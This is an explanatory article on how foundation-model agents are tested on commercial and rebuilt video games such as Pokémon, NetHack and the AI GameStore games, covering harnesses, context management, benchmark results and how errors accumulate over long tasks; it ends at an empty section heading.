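# Video games as tests of foundation-model agents on long tasks

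## How does a foundation model play a video game?

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many different tasks. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. Researchers and hobbyists have these models play commercial video games, such as Pokémon, Doom and Slay the Spire, and record how far each one gets. Finishing such a game can take a person many hours, and an early mistake may matter only much later. A long run therefore tests whether a model can read a screen and make a plan, and whether it can still keep track of what has failed and recover from a bad position after thousands of actions.

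Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical versions of a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy handheld console, are the best-known test. The player walks through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and has them fight, earns eight badges by defeating opponents called Gym Leaders, and finally faces the Elite Four and the Champion. Almost nothing in the game happens until the player presses a button, which suits a slow model.

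Most of the models in these tests are vision-language models, which are foundation models that take images and text as input and produce text. To play a game, such a model needs software, called a harness (or scaffold in some papers), that supplies pictures of the game and turns the model's written replies into key presses. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action and sees the result. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop as part of the harness, along with the tools, guardrails and management of what the model reads.

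### One step in a Game Boy game

A step is one round of observation and action. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple harness for games from the 1990s.

An emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer, runs the game and outputs the current frame as an image of 160 by 144 pixels. The harness puts this frame into a message that also describes the game's objective and controls and includes the last few frames and observations, along with a scratchpad of notes that the model wrote on earlier steps. The model replies with some reasoning, a command such as "press A", and any notes it wants to store in the scratchpad. The harness finds the command in the reply and holds the button down for a tenth of a second. The emulator advances the game, and half a second after the action the harness captures a new frame and repeats the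 process.

Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a typical reply from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, in Pokémon Red. The model writes a paragraph about a wild Zubat it has met on the way to a map coordinate, plans to flee and save resources, and then presses one button. Zhang and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for the Gemini models, which tended to write longer replies. A token is the unit in which models read and write, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. They also had a person play the first levels of a few games through the same interface, with only the information the models received, to check that the interface was not what stopped the models.

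Step size varies between harnesses. VideoGameBench accepts a single press, a series of presses or a press held for a set time, so one step may move a character by one tile or across a room. Step counts are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

Each step also involves latency, the delay between the model receiving an observation and returning an action. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports a run from August 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 saw the game only through screenshots. The 2,000 steps took 7 hours and 11 minutes, about 13 seconds each, and cost $93.87. Such pauses do little harm in Pokémon, but in Super Mario Land the enemies keep moving while the model generates its reply, unless the harness pauses the emulator.

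### Carrying information forward

The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change as it plays, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. So the harness has to send the past actions, the instructions and the tool descriptions again at every turn, as Anthropic explains for its own programming interface. All of this must fit into the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take in at once.

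Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) puts one video frame at 258 or 66 tokens, depending on the setting. If each step adds a 258-token frame and a 300-token reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window of one million tokens would fill after roughly 1,800 steps, and a window of 200,000 tokens after roughly 360. A Pokémon run of 14,000 steps would need nearly 8 million tokens.

Resending the history is also expensive. If each step adds *k* tokens, step *n* sends *nk* tokens, and a run of *N* steps sends about *kN*²/2 in total. With the figures above, filling the million-token window once means processing roughly 900 million tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual input price for text it has stored from an earlier call, which lowers the cost but does not enlarge the window.

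An agent's play seems to get worse well before its context window is full. In 2025 the independent developer Joel Zhang ran Gemini Plays Pokémon, a livestream on which Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with an elaborate harness. Google reports that once the context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but Anthropic describes a similar problem on other long tasks, where models lose coherence as the window fills and some start wrapping up their work early as they near the limit.

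Harnesses therefore discard most of the history and keep a summary. Joel Zhang's harness replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the accumulated summaries every 1,000 turns. It stored other information separately, including a list of current goals and a map that grew as the character explored. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play. Anthropic uses the word "compaction" for summarising the history so that the same agent can continue with a shorter one. The alternative is a context reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a set of handoff notes. A reset removes clutter, but it also loses any information that the notes leave out.

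A harness can also give the model a folder of files to write and reread. Anthropic compared the files that two of its models had produced after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 files, including many that recorded what minor characters had said and two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like creatures. Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories, including a file of lessons from its failures. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the notes. In a more direct test, Anthropic had models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without the files, and found that access to them helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped the older Opus 4.8.

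Bad note-keeping alone can ruin a run. Zhang and colleagues watched GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, overwrite its scratchpad when it reached a new area of the shooter Doom II. It lost its record of where it had been and went back and forth between the same areas.

### What the model receives and what it may do

The simplest input is the raw screenshot. VideoGameBench allows only this and forbids drawing any visual aids on top of it.

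A harness can also use the emulator to read the console's working memory, where the game stores the character's coordinates, the health of each creature, the contents of the bag and the type of each map tile. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of game, gets the state of Pokémon Red this way and converts it into text. These values are exact and can include facts that a player would have to work out from the picture, such as whether a tile is walkable.

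Text descriptions put the state of the game into words. *PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes an entirely text-based system for Pokémon Red in which one agent plans, another executes and a third judges the outcome, each with its own memory. Values read from the game's memory usually reach the model as text too, but a description can also come from the game's own messages or from a program that labels the picture. Joel Zhang's harness gave Gemini 2.5 Pro memory values, written out as text, and a partly overlaid screenshot, because the model had trouble reading the Game Boy screen directly.

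Sources disagree about how much this help matters. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of test environments built on Game Boy games, attributes the finished Pokémon runs to harnesses that read the game's memory and simplify perception and pathfinding. It concludes that even frontier models cannot play through a game like Pokémon without such aids. This explanation fits the 2025 Gemini run, but the general claim was already out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, from raw screenshots with a minimal harness and no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with harnesses that gave them additional tools.

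Actions vary as much as inputs do. A model that plays through button presses has the same controls as a person and must navigate every menu itself. A high-level command combines many presses. In *Orak*, for example, the model can call select_move_in_battle to choose an attack or run_away to flee, and the harness makes the necessary button presses. These commands make play faster and less error-prone, but whoever writes the list decides in advance which actions are worth including.

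The model may also act by writing a short program. The harness runs it, and only the program's output returns to the context window. In a maze, the program could search for the shortest route and issue all the button presses needed to follow it. Later versions of Gemini Plays Pokémon let the model write Python scripts for pathfinding. The 2025 version instead used another instance of Gemini, prompted to simulate a search algorithm in its reasoning. Google reports that this instance found routes of up to 50 actions, and 150 in the extreme case.

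### Earlier systems learned one game at a time

Before foundation models existed, computers played video games using specialist agents, which are systems trained on one game, usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as a change in score, and adjusts itself to make rewarding actions more likely.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console. Their neural network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and produced a number for each of the 4 to 18 available joystick actions. This number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the future score that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later points counting for less. Training moves the estimate towards

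*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward that the action brought, *s*′ is the situation it led to, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The system began by choosing at random, and over the first million frames the share of random choices fell to one in ten. After 10 million frames of training it beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three, without any access to the emulator's memory. The design and settings were the same for every game, but each game required its own training. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, records that a 2020 system succeeded on 57 Atari games, with an added controller that managed the learning in each.

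Competitive strategy games were much more demanding. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) learned to play StarCraft II, a war game in which the player commands one of three races. It first imitated human games, which alone made it better than 84% of active players. It then played in a league of agents, some of which trained only to expose the weaknesses of the others. The final system ranked above 99.8% of active players. It used a separate network for each race, saw the game through a camera view like a person's, and had a limit on how fast it could act.

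*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself for ten months. A match lasts about 20,000 steps. At each step, the system received about 16,000 values from the game engine instead of pixels, partly because OpenAI wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and partly because drawing every frame would have taken many times more computation. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game restricted to 17 of its 117 playable heroes.

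All that training produced skill in only one game. Berner and colleagues still had to adapt the network more than twenty times in ten months as the publisher updated Dota 2 and the team changed its own design. A foundation model needs no training run for a new game. The harness describes the goal and the controls in words, so the same model can play a racing game and then a puzzle game. The model can keep what it learns during a run only in its context or its notes.

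Foundation models also have drawbacks. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, roughly a hundred times as often as Fable 5 in Hu's run. The general models of early 2025 also played very poorly with little help. With raw frames and a scratchpad, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of those that Zhang and colleagues tested, completed an average of 0.48% of each game.

A foundation model also starts a famous game with some knowledge of it. Guides and video walkthroughs for almost every commercial game are online, and the training data probably includes some of them. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues keep three of their ten test games secret.

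## Why test on commercial games instead of tasks built for research?

Researchers who write their own game to test an agent own the code, know every rule and can change anything. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), for example, tests language models on simple arcade games written in a special description language, so new ones are quick to produce. Commercial games are much harder to work with, but supporters of using them argue that a game made to entertain people tests abilities that a purpose-built task can easily miss.

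### The case for commercial games

Game designers build on what players already know and can do, because people soon give up on a game they cannot work out how to play. Zhang and colleagues give this as a main reason for creating VideoGameBench. Language models were doing well on mathematics and programming problems that most people find hard, but researchers had paid less attention to perception, navigation and memory, which come naturally to people.

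A game also requires an agent to use these abilities together. In The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, all the models Zhang and colleagues tested noticed that the door out of the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but they then pressed "down" repeatedly, wherever the character was standing. Asking the models where the door was would not have revealed this problem.

Other supporters emphasise variety. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns any game that people might invent and enjoy, compared with human players who get the same amount of play. They call the set of all such games the "Multiverse of Human Games". In their view, people design games as small versions of real activities, such as planning, managing resources and deceiving a rival, and play them partly as practice. If so, a representative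 sample of games would also sample the skills people need in life. It would miss some, however, because people choose games for fun and many useful skills are not fun to practise.

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, also favours commercial games for their variety. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which Togelius and colleagues point out that a system trained on one game can fail after a small change in colours or positions. Mastering one game is therefore weak evidence of adaptability. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their proposed test, in which one model would play and win the top 100 games on the iOS App Store or on Steam, an online shop for computer games. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a co-author of *AI GameStore*, suggests using the same charts in GamesBeat's *Inside Arkadium’s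 GameLab* (2026). The charts change constantly, so developers could not tune a model to a fixed list.

Games also make success easy to recognise. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a platform where models compete at strategy games, cites their "clear, unambiguous signal of success". A player wins, loses or reaches the next level, and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. Most commercial games also start easy and become harder, so in principle they can separate weak players from strong ones. This did not work well for the models of early 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on ten games, and 48 of the 50 scores were zero, so opening levels that are easy for people may still be too hard for a model.

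### How much do players rely on familiar cues?

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a small browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, reward and shortest route to the door.

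The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. The players knew to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but the researchers did not tell them the goal. The time limit was 30 minutes.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
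| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual cues to objects, their meaning or their use | 20 | 40 |

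In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding the meaning of objects hurt players' performance less than hiding which parts of the screen were objects. Without any of these cues, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average leaves out those who quit, it understates the difficulty.

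To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller version of the game. The agent began with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Its performance did not change significantly when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the cues to where it could walk and climb. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attribute this slowdown to the agent's type of neural network, which tends by design to treat similar-looking patches alike. The results support their explanation that people rely on prior knowledge, although the full game was too hard for the agent and the averages cover only training runs that succeeded.

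A person's quick success at a new game therefore reflects years of experience with objects, pictures and other games, as well as reasoning on the spot. A benchmark that compares a model with people partly measures whether the model has similar background knowledge and can apply it to what is on the screen. This is useful to Zhang and colleagues, who want to know whether models share the assumptions that help people learn, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to compare learning from scratch, because the human players already have that knowledge.

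Human assumptions can also hurt players' performance. In another experiment by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

Dubey and colleagues did not test foundation models, which differ from both groups of players. A foundation model has probably been trained on many statements that keys open doors, but it may still fail to recognise a key in a small, blocky picture or to move the character to it.

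### The case against

Dubey and colleagues could hide one cue at a time because they had built the game. Publishers of commercial games usually keep the source code private, so researchers cannot easily change only one rule or picture. This makes it hard to find out why an agent failed.

All five models scored zero on The Incredible Machine, a 1990s puzzle game in VideoGameBench in which players use the mouse to arrange ropes, springs and other parts into a working contraption. Zhang and colleagues also wrote three simple practice games, each with ten targets or levels and a limit of 250 actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked on all ten targets in the first. In the second, which required dragging a marker along a path, Claude completed one of ten levels and Gemini none. In the third, Claude solved eight of ten mazes and Gemini five. Zhang and colleagues needed a purpose-built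 task to see that the zeros on The Incredible Machine may owe as much to trouble with the mouse as to poor reasoning about the puzzles.

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) respond to the same problem by changing the harness. They use six popular games and supply separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which they can switch on and off. If a model plays much better once a module describes the screen in words, poor perception was probably holding it back. The modules help researchers identify a model's weaknesses, but don't give them control over the game's rules and levels.

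Licensing is another obstacle. Ying and colleagues note that most commercial games have proprietary licences, and that using them in a public benchmark would require agreements with developers and publishers that are costly and often impossible to get. A team can publish its prompts and harness, but it generally cannot share the game itself. Publishers also update games after release, so a later team may test a different version. Old cartridge games don't receive updates, but researchers still generally cannot share copies of them.

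Testing on commercial games also takes a great deal of engineering, because they run on different engines and operating systems, and each may need its own way of capturing the screen and sending key presses. Game companies usually won't share records of how people play, so researchers have to recruit players for a human baseline. Ying and colleagues add two problems that affect the scores themselves: many games keep running while a slow model chooses its next action, and only the model's developers can check which games were in its training data.

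Finally, long games are expensive to run. VideoGameBench's rules allow each run twenty times the length of a video walkthrough, which comes to more than 226 hours for Pokémon Crystal and almost 82 for Doom II. Zhang and colleagues could not afford this, so they ran each model once per game and stopped runs early when progress was insufficient. They repeated three of the games with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found little variation, but scores so close to zero could not vary much. A stronger model that sometimes finishes a game and sometimes gets stuck halfway would need more and longer runs.

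### Rebuilding popular games

Ying and colleagues try to keep the variety of commercial games without running the originals. Their *AI GameStore* is a collection of 100 small games, modeled on popular ones, that a language model wrote with human help.

The initial pool included the App Store's top 100 games in each of five categories and 15 countries (7,500 chart entries), plus the top 500 independent games on Steam. These were filtered by player ratings and reviews. A language model then scored the remaining games for suitability, including whether a person could play the game within minutes and whether it could produce a numerical score.

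A language model received a description of each selected game and wrote a new version in JavaScript, a programming language that runs in web browsers. The system tested this version with simulated play. People then played it and described problems in ordinary language, and the model revised the code. This human stage took about half an hour on average per accepted game. Every game had to work with the keyboard alone, allow pauses, have several levels of increasing difficulty and award more points as the player progressed.

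Each of 106 human players tried ten different games for two minutes apiece, so about eleven people played each game. The models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused while they generated each reply. The harness was much like the one in VideoGameBench, and each reply set the key presses for the next second of play. Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100.

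| Model | Score over 100 games (human median = 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 |

These scores are geometric means, so low results pull them down strongly. A model that scored 1 on one game and 100 on another would have a geometric mean of 10 but an ordinary average of 50.5. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the leading models means little. All seven models date from 2025.

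Slow reactions do not explain the gap. The models' scores were about the same on games that require little precise timing, and the models had far more time to think than people did, often spending at least 20 minutes on a two-minute game. Some mistakes were elementary. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but quickly learned to avoid it.

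The harness mattered too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 12.5 on ten of the games when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.9 on the same ten in the standard harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Rebuilding games answers several of the objections. Ying and colleagues have published the code and ten of the games under a licence that permits copying. They keep the other 90 private, available on request, so that developers cannot train on them. They can also change one rule at a time. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. A volunteer proposed a variant in which the cat moves freely and chases the mouse when the mouse is in sight, so players have to think about what the cat can see. A language model wrote the new version.

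### What rebuilding loses

Ying and colleagues tested how closely the copies resemble the originals. Twenty-five people played some of the ten public games, then watched two 30-second clips, one from the original and one from an unrelated game. They rated the similarity of the game mechanics at 86 out of 100 for the original and 17 for the unrelated game. The copies are clearly recognisable, but telling the original from a random game is easy. A short clip also cannot show whether a copy has the depth that players would find in the original after several hours.

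The largest loss is length, since each of the 100 games is a single two-minute episode. The collection therefore does not test whether an agent can pursue a goal for hours or recover from a mistake made much earlier. The selection process favoured games that people can learn to play in minutes, and a role-playing game like Pokémon would lose most of its content in a two-minute version. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and plan longer games with richer stories.

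The mix of skills is also uneven. Three of the researchers rated how heavily each game relies on seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.2 for visual processing and 2.0 for well-timed movement, but only 0.95 for planning and 0.2 for memory. No game depended mainly on memory and only four depended mainly on planning, so the collection offers little evidence about either ability, although Ying and colleagues conclude that models struggle particularly with memory, long-term planning and learning hidden rules. Models averaged 3.6% of the human score on the four planning games, compared with 15.5% on the 17 games that depended mainly on visual processing.

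Rebuilding games also doesn't fully separate the skills they test. Models came close to the human median mostly on games that relied heavily on a single skill, and did worse on games that required more. This may be because models have trouble combining skills, but games that require more skills may also simply be harder. Ying and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each skill statistically, but 100 games were too few for a reliable result.

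Publishers could avoid the licensing problem and the losses from rebuilding by opening their own games to researchers. The publisher Arkadium does this in a project called GameLab, whose researchers include Tenenbaum and Ying. On the leaderboard that Arkadium published in 2026, GPT-5.5 won 73.8% of its games of gin rummy and Claude Opus 4.7 won 44.0%, against a human baseline of 79.9%. In Block Champ, where players fit pieces onto a board, GPT-5.5 averaged 899 points and people averaged 1,397. These models came much closer to human scores than the models in *AI GameStore* did, but they were newer and played different games. Arkadium owns the games, runs the leaderboard and sponsored the GamesBeat article about the project, so it has an interest in how the results look.

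## How does a long game differ from a short gridworld task?

The games in *AI GameStore* last two minutes each, and many other tests of agents are just as short. A common kind is the gridworld, a simple artificial environment in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In BabyAI, for example, the agent receives an instruction such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key", and the task ends when it has done so. In a long game, the agent repeats the same cycle of observing and acting thousands of times, so errors have more chances to accumulate. The agent also needs abilities that a ten-step task hardly uses.

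### Measuring the length of a game

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps, or the amount of playing time, between its start and its goal. Steps are dependent when an action in one changes the situation in later ones. The first three figures below come from *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combines six existing game environments.

| Task | Typical length |
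|---|---|
| One BabyAI instruction | About 10 actions |
| Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft | About 1,000 actions |
| NetHack, a dungeon game that ends for good when the character dies | 10,000 to 100,000 actions |
| Pokémon, with a simple harness | 14,000 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 to earn three of the eight badges |
| The Witcher 3, a modern role-playing game | About 83,000 keyboard and mouse inputs per hour |

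BabyAI, Crafter and NetHack all use grids, but people master BabyAI in seconds, Crafter in hours and NetHack in years. A grid does not by itself make a task short.

These figures are in different units, and one reply from a model can contain many actions. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents take up to 20,000 actions in a game of NetHack but also send 30 at a time, so an agent could use all 20,000 in 667 replies.

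The figure for The Witcher 3 exaggerates the number of decisions even more, because most of the inputs are mouse readings, which the recording software took 20 times a second. The figure comes from *GameHorizon Suite*, for which Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 experienced players for 5,000 hours in 21 modern games. To get closer to what players were trying to do, they had a vision-language model describe the recordings at three further levels: short operations of 1 to 5 seconds, medium goals of 1 to 2 minutes and long strategies of 5 to 8 minutes. An average hour of The Witcher 3 contained about 2,000 short operations, 44 medium goals and 11 long strategies. They limited strategies to 8 minutes partly because current models have trouble with longer clips, so even a long strategy covers a tiny part of a game that lasts for days.

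Converting steps into hours is just as uncertain. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TextAtari* that a person would take about a week to complete a task of 100,000 steps. But their benchmark, which describes Atari games in text, gives the model about five observations a second, and at that rate 100,000 steps take about five and a half hours.

Few benchmarks come near that length. *TextAtari* surveyed 163 benchmarks that require a series of decisions and found a median length of around 10 steps. Tasks on websites and in ordinary software typically took fewer than 50 steps, many text and video games approached 500, and only four benchmarks reached 100,000. One reason is cost. To save money, *TextAtari* stopped its own runs after 1,000 steps, or a little over three minutes of play. Running three small language models on 23 games still took 820,000 minutes of computing, or about 19 months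 on a single graphics processor.

A limit on the number of decisions can turn a long game into a much shorter test. *System1-Arena* (2026) allows 64 to 128 decisions in most of its BabyAI tasks, which leaves plenty of room for detours, but it stops NetHack after 2,000, far too few to win.

The length of a run also depends on the agent. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran two open models on 303 short games. The weaker model took 72.8 turns per game on average and the stronger one 23.9, probably because the stronger model more often went straight to the goal. A high step count can therefore mean either that the game is long or that the agent got lost.

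### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the run, its chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
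| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to calculate the longest task an agent can complete with a given probability of success *s*. That task has *H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps, and the last column of the table shows *H* when *s* is 50%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long, so short tests can hide large differences between models. To have an even chance of surviving 10,000 actions in NetHack, an agent would have to average no more than one fatal mistake in about 14,400 actions.

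Most games are more forgiving, because a player who loses a battle or takes a wrong turn can usually try again. If a game has 20 milestones, such as battles or level exits, and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each one per try, its chance of finishing with only one try at each is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With five tries at each, its chance of passing each milestone rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and its chance of passing all 20 is about 53%. To do as well without retries, the agent would have to pass each milestone on the first try about 97% of the time.

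Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy, but an agent can recover only from failures it notices. Suppose it detects only half of its failures and otherwise carries on as if it had succeeded, for example by leaving behind a key it wrongly believes it has picked up. Even with five tries available at each milestone, its chance of finishing falls from 53% to about 0.03%.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often false. A model that returns to the same position with the same information may make the same mistake, so retries help most when the agent changes something between them. If the agent passes ten of the milestones 90% of the time and the other ten only 10% of the time, its average success rate is still 50% per try, but its chance of finishing with five tries at each milestone is only about 0.01%.

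The chance of success can also change during a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that the accuracy of real models varies over a long task, and that they may correct some of their own mistakes. Steps also differ in importance. A wasted move in an empty room has almost no effect, while drinking the wrong potion in NetHack can end the game.

### Does performance fall as the horizon grows?

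Figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check of this arithmetic. The researchers gave 12 models 20 tasks in Minecraft, each with two to six subtasks, such as collecting milk, making a cake and putting it on a table. The models could use up to 400 calls on each subtask. When a model failed a subtask, the researchers reset the game to the state that success would have produced, so the model could attempt the rest. A model passed the full task only if it completed every subtask without a reset.

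| Model | Subtasks passed | Full tasks passed | Full tasks expected if subtasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% (41 of 62) | 45% (9 of 20) | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% (35 of 62) | 30% (6 of 20) | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 47% (29 of 62) | 10% (2 of 20) | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% (23 of 62) | 10% (2 of 20) | 5% |

The last column raises the subtask rate to the power of 3.1, the average number of subtasks in a task. Allowing for tasks of different lengths would raise these figures by at most about seven percentage points. Performance falls as tasks get longer, but for the two best models it falls less than it would if the subtasks were independent. A likely reason is that the subtasks within a task often share a theme, so a model that can craft a wooden pickaxe can probably also craft a wooden axe. The sample is small, and nine passes out of 20 are compatible with a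 true rate from about 26% to 66%. The resets also give the model a clean start after every failure, so the subtask scores don't reflect the damage an early mistake would do to later play.

Wang and colleagues also asked 44 models four-option multiple-choice questions about recorded play. Average accuracy rose with the horizon, from 57.3% for choosing the inputs for a short operation, to 65.1% for breaking a medium goal into operations, to 71.6% for matching a video with a consistent set of strategy, goal, operation and inputs. This does not mean that long horizons are easier, because the questions about inputs required an exact sequence of controls, while the options in the last group contained more information.

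Two smaller comparisons, each with four models and 200 questions per condition, are more informative. From video frames alone, the models identified the player's current action 44.5% of the time and the next one 34.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They named the goal behind a series of operations 98.4% of the time, but chose the operations that would achieve a given goal only 69.5% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the questions, because several sequences can achieve the same goal. Still, an agent in the middle of a game faces the harder task, since it has a goal and must work out what to do next.

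### What else changes in a long game

In a short task, almost everything the agent needs may be in view or in its recent history. In a long game, more of what it needs is out of view, and for longer. NetHack players uncover the map only by exploring, and they may need to know where a staircase is hundreds of turns after passing it. Paglieri and colleagues gave each model its last 16 observations, which cover a typical BabyAI task from beginning to end but less than 0.2% of a 10,000-turn NetHack game.

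Consequences also arrive later. The models in *BALROG* could collect wood, make tools and fight in Crafter, but they did not learn to build shelters, which protect the player from monsters that come at night. A player killed at night has to connect the death with not having built a shelter during the day. This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions led to a result. Some mistakes also become permanent long before they cause visible trouble. In Boxoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a box in the wrong corner can make the level impossible to finish, even though the player can still move freely. None of the models tested in 2024 solved any of these puzzles.

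In a long game, exploration becomes a task of its own. In one text game in *BALROG*, the player searches a house for a coin. An efficient player would search room by room and remember which rooms were left. The models often went back into rooms they had already searched and missed other parts of the house. Such backtracking takes only a few moves on a small map, but it can use up most of a run in a large game.

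Finally, the agent has to set many of its own goals. A BabyAI instruction names the object to find. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as finding resources and making tools, but the player must decide which to pursue next while staying fed and alive. In NetHack, the official goal is more than 50 dungeon levels away and is little help in deciding whether to fight, rest or look for food.

A harness can supply some of these goals. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested models on Craftax, an expanded version of Crafter with nine floors, using a text map of the surroundings. One of their harnesses kept a compact memory of plans and landmarks and added guidance for the current floor. With this harness and maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% of the possible reward over five games. With a basic harness that only re-sent the history, the model levelled off near 11%. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4%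 with the guidance, but in only one game.

Some short gridworlds also have these problems. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games, the agent has to discover the goal for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### BALROG, from BabyAI to NetHack

*BALROG* tested 2024 models on increasingly long games. At every turn, the model read a description of the situation and named one action, without tools or notes. The table gives the text-only scores of GPT-4o, one of the two best models overall. The NetHack score comes from BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* and the others from a report by The Decoder.

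| Environment | Typical length in turns | GPT-4o score (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 10 | 78% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 100 | Just over 40% |
| Baba Is AI (puzzles in which players change the rules) | 100 | 34% |
| Crafter | 1,000 | 33% |
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.37% |

The scores fall as the games get longer, but the longer games differ in other ways too. NetHack has far more rules, monsters and items than BabyAI. The scores also don't measure quite the same thing. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, a model gets either 0 or 100 for a BabyAI or Baba Is AI task, but gets partial credit for each achievement in Crafter. The partial credit may be why GPT-4o did about as well in Crafter as in puzzles a tenth as long.

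In NetHack, GPT-4o's standard error was as large as its average, which implies that only one of its five games scored above zero. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% and was the only one in the main comparison to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Adding pictures to the text did not help GPT-4o, which averaged 22.6% with both across the environments that have pictures.

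### The knowing-doing gap

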